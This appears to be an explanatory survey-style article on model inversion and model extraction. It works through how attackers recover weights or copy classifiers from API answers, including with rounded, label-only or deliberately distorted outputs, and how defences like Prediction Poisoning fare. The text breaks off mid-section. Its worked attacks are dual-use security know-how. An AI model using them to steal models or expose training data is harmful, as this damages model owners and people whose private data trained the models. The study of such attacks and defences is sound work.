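# Model inversion and model extraction through queries, and whether restricting outputs or masking gradients prevents them

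## What a model's answers reveal, and two ways of hiding it

In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct its training data or infer private facts about the people in that data. In a model extraction attack, the attacker uses the model's answers to copy its behaviour or work out its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither requires breaking into a system, and many of these attacks need only the ability to send an input and read the reply, which every customer has.

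An owner who wants to prevent this without closing the service has two broad options. Output restriction makes the service return less with each answer. Gradient masking distorts the gradients that many attacks use to guide their search. How much either helps depends on what the attacker wants and how many questions the attacker can ask.

### What a deployed model returns

A deployed model is one that its owner runs for other people to use, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft typically charge by the query, and their customers see inputs and outputs but not the model's architecture or parameters (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*).

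A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Take one that reads handwritten digits. For each picture it computes ten raw scores, or logits, one per digit, and turns them into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_0) + e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_9))

Here z_i is the logit for digit i and p_i is the probability the model assigns to that digit. The ten probabilities, or confidence scores, add up to one. The service may return all ten or only the most probable digit.

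A language model does much the same thing with a far longer list of classes, called tokens, which are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. It computes a logit for every token, picks one token according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The user normally sees only the chosen tokens. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer.

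An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs has query access, also called black-box access, while one who holds the weights has white-box access and can compute gradients directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places a range of "gray-box" attackers in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights. The narrowest form of query access to a classifier is label-only access, which returns the top answer without any score. Cryptographers call this the hard-label setting.

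### What attackers want

Attackers have three goals that concern the training data, one of which is model inversion. Suppose a face recogniser returns a confidence score for each employee of a firm. An attacker who has only a name can start from a grey image, keep every change that raises the score for that name, and end up with a picture of a face. Vassilev and colleagues caution that this picture is a representative of the class, similar to the training photographs but not one of them. The term "model inversion" also covers working out a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's genotype, from a model's output and some known facts about the patient.

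Training-data extraction tries to recover actual examples from the training data. For example, someone types the opening words of an old email, and a chatbot that memorised the email in training completes it with the sender's phone number.

In membership inference, the attacker seeks much less information. They already have a record and want to know whether it was in the training set. If the training set consisted of patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference is also part of training-data extraction, because an attacker who has collected a large amount of generated text needs to tell memorised passages from invented ones.

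The remaining goals concern the model. A rival firm might send a chatbot 100,000 questions and train its own model on the replies. Training one model on another's outputs is distillation, and the rival's model is a surrogate for the original. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the attack as a minimisation. With a budget of B queries, the attacker collects pairs of an input x and the target's answer M(x), then looks for the surrogate M′ that makes the total loss as small as possible:

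M′ = argmin Σ L(M′(x), M(x))

The loss L measures how much the two answers differ. The usual score for such a copy is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. A copy can therefore be more accurate than the original and still have low fidelity.

Recovering weights is a stricter aim than copying behaviour. In the simplest case, a model predicts a flat's price as w × area + b. Querying it about two flats of different sizes gives two equations, which can be solved exactly for w and b. Deep networks are much harder. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that even finding a functionally equivalent network is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Because this result concerns the worst case, an owner cannot rely on it to protect any particular network. They also note that extraction is often a step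 towards further attacks, since an attacker who has recovered the weights can carry out white-box attacks.

The five goals are worth keeping separate because a defence can block one without blocking another. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much one training record can change what a model reveals. This protects the records but gives no guarantee against copying the model.

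### The ladder of outputs

Suppose the digit classifier receives a picture of a seven. Its logits are 6.1 for the digit 7, 4.0 for 1, 3.2 for 9 and zero for each of the other seven digits. The table lists forms the owner's answer could take. The last column gives an upper limit, in bits, on the information in one answer if the service stores each unrounded score as a 32-bit number. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely.

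| What the service returns | The answer for this picture | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| All ten logits | 6.1, 4.0, 3.2 and seven zeros | 320 bits |
| All ten probabilities | 0.8381, 0.1026, 0.0461 and seven times 0.0019 | about 288 bits |
| Probabilities rounded to two decimals | 0.84, 0.10, 0.05 and seven times 0.00 | about 67 bits |
| The top two, rounded | 7: 0.84; 1: 0.10 | about 20 bits |
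| The label alone | 7 | about 3.3 bits |

The first step down, from logits to probabilities, hides almost nothing. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that common offset is lost, but taking the logarithms of the probabilities recovers everything else. Rounding removes fine detail. Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself, so an owner who clips at 0.80 would report 0.80 for the seven. Returning only the k highest scores, the "top k", removes the tail. Owners can combine these measures, and which output reveals more then depends on the details. For example, two scores at full precision can carry about 70 bits, slightly more than ten rounded ones.

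Language models can also return outputs at different levels of detail. The most detailed output is the full list of logits for every token in the vocabulary, which commercial services do not normally return. The next level is a short list of likely tokens. In its developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), OpenAI offered the log probability of each output token, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. A user of its developer forum later posted a working request for twenty in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* The least detailed output is text without probabilities.

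The most restrictive option is to return only the final answer, without the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI has withheld raw reasoning from users of its hosted models since it introduced o1 in September 2024, and it gave competitive advantage as one of the reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted this as not wanting others to train models on its reasoning work. For the later models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users get a summary instead of the raw trace, and gives safety as the reason. Anyone who runs one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models can read the whole trace because the weights are public, but OpenAI wrote in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models would not offer this "for the time being".

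### Why the number of queries matters as much as the answer

An answer carries log₂(n) bits if it can take n forms and the attacker considers them all equally likely. A label out of ten therefore carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, while ten 32-bit scores can carry up to 320. A label carries less if the attacker could have guessed it. The label "7" for an obvious seven carries almost no information, so attackers who see only labels send inputs close to a decision boundary, where the answer changes from one label to another.

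Cutting each answer from 320 bits to 3.3 raises the number of queries an attacker needs, but it caps the total information an attacker can collect only if the owner also limits queries. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each contains 320,000 bits. An attacker who knows nothing about the weights in advance needs at least 1,000 answers to determine every bit from full scores, and at least about 96,000 from labels. If a thousand queries cost one dollar, the attacker's minimum bill rises from $1 to $96. If the owner also limits each customer to 10,000 queries, a single customer can collect at most about 33,000 bits from labels, a tenth of what full recovery requires.

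This arithmetic gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs to recover every bit of every weight. Real attacks usually need many more, because the answers reveal overlapping information. However, an attacker who only wants a surrogate that behaves like the original does not need every bit. Membership inference seeks a single bit, whether a record was in the training data, so counting bits cannot show that a label-only service is safe from it.

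When a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token in its reply carries up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply carries up to about 8,300. Ordinary prose carries far less because it is predictable, but a chatbot that returns only text still reveals much more per answer than a classifier that returns only a label.

Vassilev and colleagues list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences against model extraction, but warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them. For example, an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

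### Gradients, and what it means to mask them

A gradient tells an attacker which way to move. For a model that turns an input x into a score f(x), it lists how fast the score rises or falls as each part of the input changes. For the i-th part, say one pixel, the slope is approximately

∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

where h is a small step and e_i means "change pixel i and nothing else". If brightening one pixel by 0.01 lifts the score for "7" from 0.8381 to 0.8384, the slope there is 0.03. An attacker with white-box access can compute the slopes for every pixel at once. An attacker with query access can estimate them from the formula, at a cost of 785 queries for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels: one for the original and one for each changed pixel. The face-reconstruction attack above follows such slopes uphill. Training uses gradients too, but there the quantities that change are the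 weights.

Gradient masking makes these slopes useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the weakness they would have led to. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) already uses the term for a category of defences. Masking is like cutting steps into a smooth hillside. A walker in fog who feels for the slope underfoot finds level ground almost everywhere, but the hill is as high as before. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that masking may make gradient-based attacks fail, but the harmful inputs still exist and another method can find them. Masking doesn't have to be deliberate. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) raises the possibility that a defence relies on it despite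 its designers' best efforts.

Output restriction can have a similar effect on an attacker who relies on queries. In the pixel example, both scores round to 0.84 at two decimals, so the estimated slope is zero. But rounding happens after the model computes its scores, so it doesn't hinder an attacker with white-box access, who has the weights and can read the logits. Masking can hinder even that attacker because it changes the gradients of the model itself or of the steps around it.

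People use "output clipping" loosely for rounding, capping, top-k lists and bare labels, all of which change the model's answers but not the model itself. Gradient clipping, by contrast, is a step in private training. The training program limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise before updating the weights, so that no single record can change the model much. This affects what the model learns, regardless of what the service later returns.

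### How to judge a defence

Suppose a model's owner adds fresh random noise to every confidence score. An attack designed for clean scores may fail, and the owner may conclude that the defence works. But an attacker who knows about the noise can send the same picture 100 times and average the replies, which shrinks the typical error tenfold. This is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that is built after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities). If the owner then changes the defence, the test has to start again.

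It is fair to assume the attacker knows this. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. An owner may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and queries do not reveal it. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who can predict the clean output can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector. For output restrictions, the adaptive attacker therefore knows the rounding rule or the length of the top-k list but still has only query access.

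*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence, so an owner has no standard attack to run as a test. One successful attack refutes a claim of security, but a failed attack does not prove the claim, and how strongly it supports the claim depends on how hard the attackers tried.

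The test for each defence is what an attacker who knows about it can still do, how many queries and how much money or computing time the attack requires, and how much the defence harms honest users. The attack's requirements are most informative when compared with the attacker's alternatives. Copying a model makes little sense if it costs more than training a comparable one from scratch, but raising the cost of an attack from one dollar to a hundred will deter hardly any attackers.

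Restricting what a model returns also makes it less useful to honest users. A clinic that sends doubtful scans to a specialist cannot tell which ones are doubtful if the model returns only a label and no confidence score. In their survey of prediction services, Zhao and colleagues treat the trade-off between protection and service quality as one of the main difficulties for providers. Hiding a model's reasoning deprives developers of useful information. Willison, who builds software on language models, called it "a big step backwards" that he could run a complex prompt and not see key details of how the model had handled it.

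## Copying classifiers behind prediction APIs, with full, rounded and distorted answers

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers in commercial use and one of the easiest to copy. It estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each input is a list of d numbers, called features, such as income and existing debt. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

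p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w·x means w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. The owner keeps d + 1 numbers secret, the d weights and the constant. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that d + 1 queries are enough to recover all of them if the service returns p at high precision.

The exponential looks like an obstacle, but it disappears in two steps. The probability of "no" is 1 − p, and dividing p by 1 − p leaves e^(w·x + b). Taking the logarithm then gives

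ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left side is called the log-odds, and the attacker can calculate it from the returned score. The attacker also chose x, so only w and b are unknown, and each answer gives one linear equation in them. The attacker can solve for these d + 1 unknowns with d + 1 equations, as long as no equation follows from the others. With two features, this means querying three inputs that do not lie on a straight line.

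The attacker can choose all these inputs in advance and send them in a single batch. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set, so a model trained on a million loans is as quick to copy as one trained on a thousand.

### One loan model, attacked three ways

Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income (x_1) and existing debt (x_2), each scaled from −1 to 1 with the average applicant at 0. The lender approves a loan when p is above 0.5. The secret weights are 1.5 for income and −0.9 for debt, and b is 0.6. A rival sends three queries.

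| Query (x_1, x_2) | Exact p | Log-odds | Rounded p | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.645656 | 0.600 | 0.65 | 0.619 |
| (1, 0) | 0.890903 | 2.100 | 0.89 | 2.091 |
| (0, 1) | 0.425557 | −0.300 | 0.43 | −0.282 |

With exact probabilities, the first query gives b = 0.6, because both features are zero. The second adds one unit of income and raises the log-odds from 0.6 to 2.1, so the weight on income is 1.5. The third adds one unit of debt instead and lowers the log-odds from 0.6 to −0.3, so the weight on debt is −0.9 and the rival has the whole model.

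If the lender rounds to two decimals, the same calculation gives weights of 1.472 and −0.901 and a constant of 0.619. This copy approves an applicant with average income and a debt of 0.68, whom the lender would reject. But the two models disagree on only about 1% of possible inputs, all of them close to the decision boundary. The rival can also reduce the error by choosing inputs with middling scores, because rounding shifts the log-odds by at most about 0.02 when p is near 0.5, but by as much as 0.7 when p is near 0.99.

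With labels alone, the rival can't obtain log-odds, so it searches for the decision boundary. The lender approves (0, 0) and rejects (0, 1), so the boundary must cross the line between them. The rival queries the midpoint, (0, 0.5), and the lender approves it, so the crossing lies in the upper half. The lender rejects the next midpoint, (0, 0.75), so the crossing lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each query halves the interval, so after 20 queries it is about a million (2^20) times narrower, and the rival has located the crossing at 0.666667. A second search, from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), finds another crossing at an income of −0.4. The two searches take 43 queries in total, including the three starting points.

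The log-odds are zero on the boundary, so the two crossings give two equations:

0.666667·w_2 + b = 0 and −0.4·w_1 + b = 0

Their solution is w_1 = 2.5b and w_2 = −1.5b. The rival knows that b is positive, because the lender approves (0, 0), but cannot learn its size from labels. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number never changes the sign of w·x + b, so every positive b produces the same decisions. But the confidence depends on b. For the input (1, 0), the true b of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.891, while b = 1 gives 0.971 and b = 0.1 gives 0.587.

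If the lender returns only labels, it keeps its confidence scale secret, but a rival can still copy its decision rule and approve the same applicants. A rival that wants to set interest rates according to risk also needs the scale, which is a single number. It could estimate that number from its own customers' repayment records, though the estimate might not match the lender's.

A rival can also get around rounding with binary search. Between (0, 0) and (0, 1), the reported score changes from 0.55 to 0.54 at the point where the true probability is 0.545. About twenty queries locate this point closely enough to give the rival an almost exact equation. Three such points that do not lie on one line are enough to recover all three numbers, including the confidence scale. Fixed rounding therefore makes the attack take about twenty times as many queries but does not stop the rival from recovering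 the numbers.

### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues first copied two-class logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries per model on average and never more than 113. Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At the price Google then charged, at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

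They then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. On Amazon, a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features and ten classes had 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. The attack used 650 queries, took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. Other Amazon models were harder to copy because the service by default divided each numerical feature into bins and learned a separate weight for each bin. The attackers did not know where the bins began, so they used binary search to find the values at which the score jumped. For a model that predicted income from census data, the whole attack took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. All four Amazon copies matched their originals on every tested input.

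BigML let its customers charge for access to decision trees, which need a different attack. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends at a leaf, which has a label and a confidence score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so there is no equation to solve, but the score can help identify the leaf. If a tree returns a score of 0.83 for an object of size 50 and 0.91 for an otherwise identical object of size 100, the two inputs have reached different leaves, and binary search can find the size at which the path changes. Repeating this for each feature and each new leaf reveals the tree. BigML also accepted queries with missing features and answered them from the point in the tree where the next test needed a missing feature, so an attacker could uncover the tests one layer at a time from the top. For a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves, both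 methods produced an exact copy, but this shortcut reduced the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150.

Small neural networks required more queries. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one with 2,225 parameters. The equations for its parameters can't be solved directly, so they adjusted a copy until its probabilities matched those the API returned. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries it agreed on 99.96%.

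Copying a model can also expose its training data. Classifiers called kernel logistic regressions store some of their training examples. Tramèr and colleagues extracted one of these and recovered images that closely resembled individual handwritten digits from the training set. They also used extraction to speed up model inversion. An earlier query-only attack on a face recogniser needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the recogniser with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy on their own computer.

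### What rounding and labels changed

BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. For multi-class logistic regressions, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but the attack still did far better than one that used only labels. These tests did not include the search for rounding thresholds described above, so they may understate what an attacker could do.

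Rounding worked better for decision trees. Once two leaves have the same rounded score and label, the attacker can no longer tell them apart and may miss the question that separates them. For four of the six classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack. On the other two, the attack kept working until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Trees that predict a number, such as a price, gained no protection, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

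Tramèr and colleagues also tested the most obvious restriction, returning labels without scores. One attack finds a linear classifier's boundary with line searches, an idea that goes back to Lowd and Meek in 2005. It needed about 2,050 queries on average for the two-class models, 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method, adaptive retraining, needs fewer queries. It trains a rough copy, queries the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and trains it again with the new answers. The table gives the average number of queries for each type of model and how often the copy's label matched the original's.

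| Model | With full scores | With labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the label-only attack on a neural network would cost about $54, compared with less than $3 when the service returns full scores. Carefully chosen queries worked little better than random inputs for these networks. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker who spent even more on copying the model would save money over paying for predictions. But to an attacker who wants to evade a fraud detector, the copy may be worth much more than the price of the queries.

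### Copying larger networks by training on their answers

Image classifiers can have many millions of weights, too many to solve for in this way. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) reported that equation solving did no better than chance on the networks they studied. Their own attack trains a surrogate on the probabilities that the service returns for a large set of images, without trying to recover the original weights.

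An attacker can copy a classifier of bird species by sending it photographs of dogs, cars and furniture, without using the owner's training images or any other pictures of birds. The answers don't usefully describe those photographs, but they show how the classifier responds to shapes, colours and textures, and the copy learns to respond the same way. Orekondy and colleagues found that this also worked when the copy had a different architecture from the original. They made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30.

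In the later *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), the same researchers, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, ran the attack with 50,000 queries against each of six classifiers. The table compares each copy's accuracy with the original's on the same test images.

| Test set | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST (ten types of clothing) | 92.0% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR10 (ten types of animal and vehicle) | 92.0% | 78.7% |
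| CIFAR100 (100 types of object) | 72.2% | 51.9% |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 80.4% | 65.1% |
| Caltech256 (256 types of object) | 80.0% | 74.6% |

The digit and general-object copies could plausibly compete with the originals, while the clothing copy made almost four times as many mistakes. The larger copies also had an advantage, because the attackers started from a network that others had already trained on public images. A 2021 survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, describes another study in which Knockoff Nets performed well with a different architecture, provided both networks were pre-trained. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that the original attack also assumes the service always returns the complete list of probabilities.

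A classifier can often be copied almost as well from top labels alone as from full answers. Orekondy and colleagues found that returning only the top label reduced the copy's accuracy by 0.2% on CIFAR10 but by 23.4% on the bird classifier, the largest drop they observed. The number of classes probably explains much of the difference. A full answer about a photograph of a sparrow shows which of the other 199 species the classifier treats as similar, and a label omits this. CIFAR10 has only ten classes, so a label omits less, and 50,000 labels make up for most of the loss.

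A short list of scores can give an attacker nearly everything needed to copy a classifier. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked a 193-million-parameter classifier with 1,000 classes. A copy trained on all 1,000 scores for about 130,000 images had the correct class among its five best guesses 84.8% of the time. A copy trained on only the top five scores for each image reached 85.0%, so withholding the other 995 scores would not have protected the classifier from this attack.

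### A copy can be accurate without being faithful

The bird and clothing results measure the copy's accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish this from fidelity, which is the copy's agreement with the original. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of inputs if they make mistakes on different inputs.

The measure that matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A competitor selling a rival service needs an accurate copy and would rather not inherit the original's errors. An attacker who uses the copy as a surrogate to find inputs that fool the original needs it to reproduce those errors too. So does an attacker who uses it for membership inference, which works better when the copy's confidence closely matches the original's.

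For the competitor, the number of queries may matter less than having the right images. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR10 classifier using its training images without their labels, and a training method called MixMatch, which learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. With answers to 250 queries, the copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the original. The Knockoff Nets copy in the table above reached 78.7% after 50,000 queries with unrelated images. The two experiments copied different classifiers, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a limit on queries offers little protection against someone who already has plenty of relevant data. Few outsiders would have the exact training images, though a competitor in the same business might well have similar ones.

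Even a successful copy of a large model can be much less accurate than the original. The 193-million-parameter classifier was trained on a billion Instagram images, and its top prediction was correct 84.2% of the time on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Jagielski and colleagues' best copy, trained on the classifier's answers for about 130,000 ImageNet photographs, was correct 64.5% of the time. The same method with ImageNet's own labels gave 62.5%. Using the stolen answers rather than the free human labels therefore added only two points, and the copy remained almost 20 points less accurate than the original.

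Fidelity is harder to achieve because training is partly random. A network starts from random weights and trains on examples in random order, and both affect how it classifies difficult inputs. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier from the same set of answers. The copies reached about 93.4% fidelity on ordinary test images, but only 60.2% on random inputs. When they fixed the starting weights and the order of examples, fidelity on the test images rose only to 93.7%, because of small differences in the graphics processor's calculations.

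These percentages apply only to one classifier, which was about 90% accurate. In the same work, a copy of a classifier that read house numbers reached a higher fidelity, 97.6%, after 4,000 queries. Training a copy does not guarantee that it matches the original on every input, so attackers who need an exact match try to recover the original's weights. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with a single hidden layer, using high-precision scores, and later attacks extended exact recovery to deeper networks.

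### Answers that mislead the copy

Returning less detail still gives the attacker correct information. Prediction Poisoning instead changes the probabilities to misdirect the copy's training. During training, a network adjusts its weights to bring its answers closer to the ones it is learning from. Orekondy and colleagues look for false probabilities that would move the copy's weights in a direction as different as possible from the one the true probabilities would produce.

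In symbols, let y be the true list of probabilities and ỹ the list the service returns. The attacker's copy F, with weights w, would learn from them in the directions

u = −∇L(F(x; w), y) and a = −∇L(F(x; w), ỹ)

where L is the training loss and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the copy's weights. The defence chooses ỹ to make the angle between u and a as large as possible while keeping the total change to the probabilities below a limit ε. The owner cannot see the attacker's network, so the defence calculates the gradients on a stand-in. The researchers found that a network with fixed random weights worked best.

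The defence compares the answers that put all the probability on a single class and picks the one that would mislead the stand-in most. It then mixes that answer with the true one. Suppose the true answer is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the most misleading choice is the third class. Mixing 70% of the true answer with 30% of (0, 0, 1) gives (0.49, 0.14, 0.37). The total change is 0.21 + 0.06 + 0.27 = 0.54, and the first class is still the most probable.

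The same distortion would do more damage to an uncertain answer. If the true probabilities were (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), a total change of 0.54 in favour of the third class would give about (0.30, 0.23, 0.47), and the label would be wrong. This may help explain why the defence can hurt an attacker more than a typical customer. A customer of a bird classifier mostly sends clear pictures of birds and gets confident answers, but an attacker who sends pictures of furniture probably gets many uncertain answers, whose labels are easier to change.

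Orekondy and colleagues tested the defence against four copying attacks with up to 50,000 queries. It reduced the accuracy of copies by 30–53% on handwritten digits and 13–28% on birds, while lowering the accuracy of the owner's model by 1–2%. Attackers needed ten to a hundred times as many queries to do equally well. Because the defence changes each answer independently and does not try to identify suspicious customers, spreading queries over many accounts does not avoid it. By contrast, PRADA looks for suspicious patterns in each client's queries, and *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports that coordinated queries from several clients reduced its detection performance to zero.

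These results were a clear improvement on rounding and label-only answers, at least against attackers who trained on the distorted answers as they received them. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later introduced gradient redirection, which disturbed the copy's training updates more than Prediction Poisoning did. But an attacker who knows about the defence does not have to train on the answers as received.

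### How attackers respond to distorted answers

The simplest way for an attacker to get around distorted scores is to discard them and train only on the labels. Orekondy and colleagues offer a version of their defence that never changes the top label, so customers lose no accuracy. Against an attacker who uses only labels, this version can't protect the model any better than returning labels alone, which on CIFAR10 would lower the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 0.2%. To protect it further, the owner would have to return some wrong labels, and customers would receive some of them too.

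*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes a label-only attack and tests it against Prediction Poisoning and another defence, adaptive misinformation, which deliberately returns wrong answers for inputs unlike the training data. The paper also reports how much each defence reduced a CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy for honest users. Without any defence, the classifier was 91.56% accurate. One setting of Prediction Poisoning left this unchanged, and a stronger one lowered it to 89.45%. Adaptive misinformation lowered it to 91.23%, 89.10% or 85.14%, depending on its strength. At 85.14%, the classifier made about 76% more mistakes than it did without a defence.

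An attacker can also try to reverse the distortion. In the three-class example, suppose the attacker knows that the total change is 0.54 and correctly guesses that the defence raised the third class. Half of the total change went into that class, so its true probability is 0.37 − 0.27 = 0.10. The mixing kept the other two probabilities in proportion, so the attacker scales 0.49 and 0.14 up until they add to 0.90, which recovers 0.70 and 0.20. The distortion therefore hides only which class was raised, and although the owner can keep the stand-in network's random weights secret, three classes leave the attacker only three possibilities to consider.

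Real classifiers have more classes, and the attacker may not know the exact rule, but a neural network can learn the correction from examples. The attacker trains some classifiers and applies known defences to their answers, producing as many pairs of clean and distorted answers as needed. The network learns from these pairs to turn distorted answers back into clean ones. D-DAE, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, takes this general approach and trains the copy on the restored answers. The network cannot recover information that a defence has completely removed, and fresh random noise is harder to reverse than a fixed rule. But a defence must leave some information in the answers to keep them useful to customers.

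*DiMEx* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks such as BESA have begun to bypass active defences by recovering clean features from perturbed queries. Attackers who have no suitable images can generate their own, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that such attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets, and that the early images look like noise, which makes them easy to detect. The attack in *DiMEx* starts instead from an image generator that already produces realistic pictures, so its queries look natural and defences that rely on spotting unusual inputs are ineffective against them. The paper also proposes a new defence, which follows a customer's queries over time and looks for signs that they are gradually improving a copy.

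The older attacks remain in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets in its experiments, along with the basic method of training a copy on the probabilities a service returns. Zhao and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that existing theory is not enough to determine how hard a model is to extract under different constraints.

Accuracy doesn't fully measure what customers lose, because it counts only the top label. A defence can leave accuracy unchanged while making every probability unreliable. In the three-class example, the leading answer would fall from 70% to 49%, and a class with a true probability of 10% would rise to 37%. A shopping app that only needs a product name could ignore this. But if the 10% class were a dangerous diagnosis, a clinic that refers patients whenever such a diagnosis has a probability above 20% would make an unnecessary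 referral.

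## Recovering a network's exact weights from labels alone

An attacker who needs an exact copy of a network can try to recover its weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare this to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are designed to be accurate, not to withstand attackers who choose the inputs and study the outputs.

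Some attacks that recover a network's weights need its exact logits, and researchers who worked on them regarded label-only access as a defence, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Since 2024, several groups have recovered weights from labels alone, but only from small networks.

### A network made of flat pieces

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed function. Most of this research concerns networks that use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with two inputs computes

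h = max(0, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)

On one side of the line w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b = 0, the neuron is off and outputs zero. On the other side it is on, and its output rises steadily with distance from the line. A graph of the output looks like a sheet of paper folded along that line, with one half lying on a table and the other sloping upwards.

A network with many ReLU neurons has many folds. Between folds, no neuron switches on or off, so the network reduces to one weighted sum of its inputs and its graph has a constant slope. At each fold, one neuron switches and the slope changes abruptly. The fold's position and angle depend on that neuron's weights, so an attacker who can locate the fold precisely can work backwards to the weights.

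### Reading one neuron from exact scores

Suppose a network has two inputs and returns one exact score. One of its neurons has secret weights of 2 and −4 and a constant of 1, and the next layer multiplies that neuron's output by 0.5. Near the fold, the other neurons together contribute 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0.1, so the network computes

f(x_1, x_2) = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0.1 + 0.5 · max(0, 2x_1 − 4x_2 + 1)

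The attacker measures the slope at different places along a line through the input space. If two slopes differ, there is a fold somewhere between them, and binary search can find it. Say this leads to the point (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0.600. The attacker then takes a small step h in some direction, takes the same step in the opposite direction, and calculates

bend = (f(one step forward) + f(one step back) − 2 · f(the starting point)) / h

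On a flat piece the bend is zero, because the score rises on one side by as much as it falls on the other. The other neurons' contributions therefore cancel, and only the neuron that switches affects the result. These are the values for h = 0.01.

| Inputs changed | Scores one step forward and back | Bend |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.613 and 0.597 | 1.0 |
| x_2 | 0.607 and 0.613 | 2.0 |
| Both, by the same amount | 0.610 and 0.600 | 1.0 |

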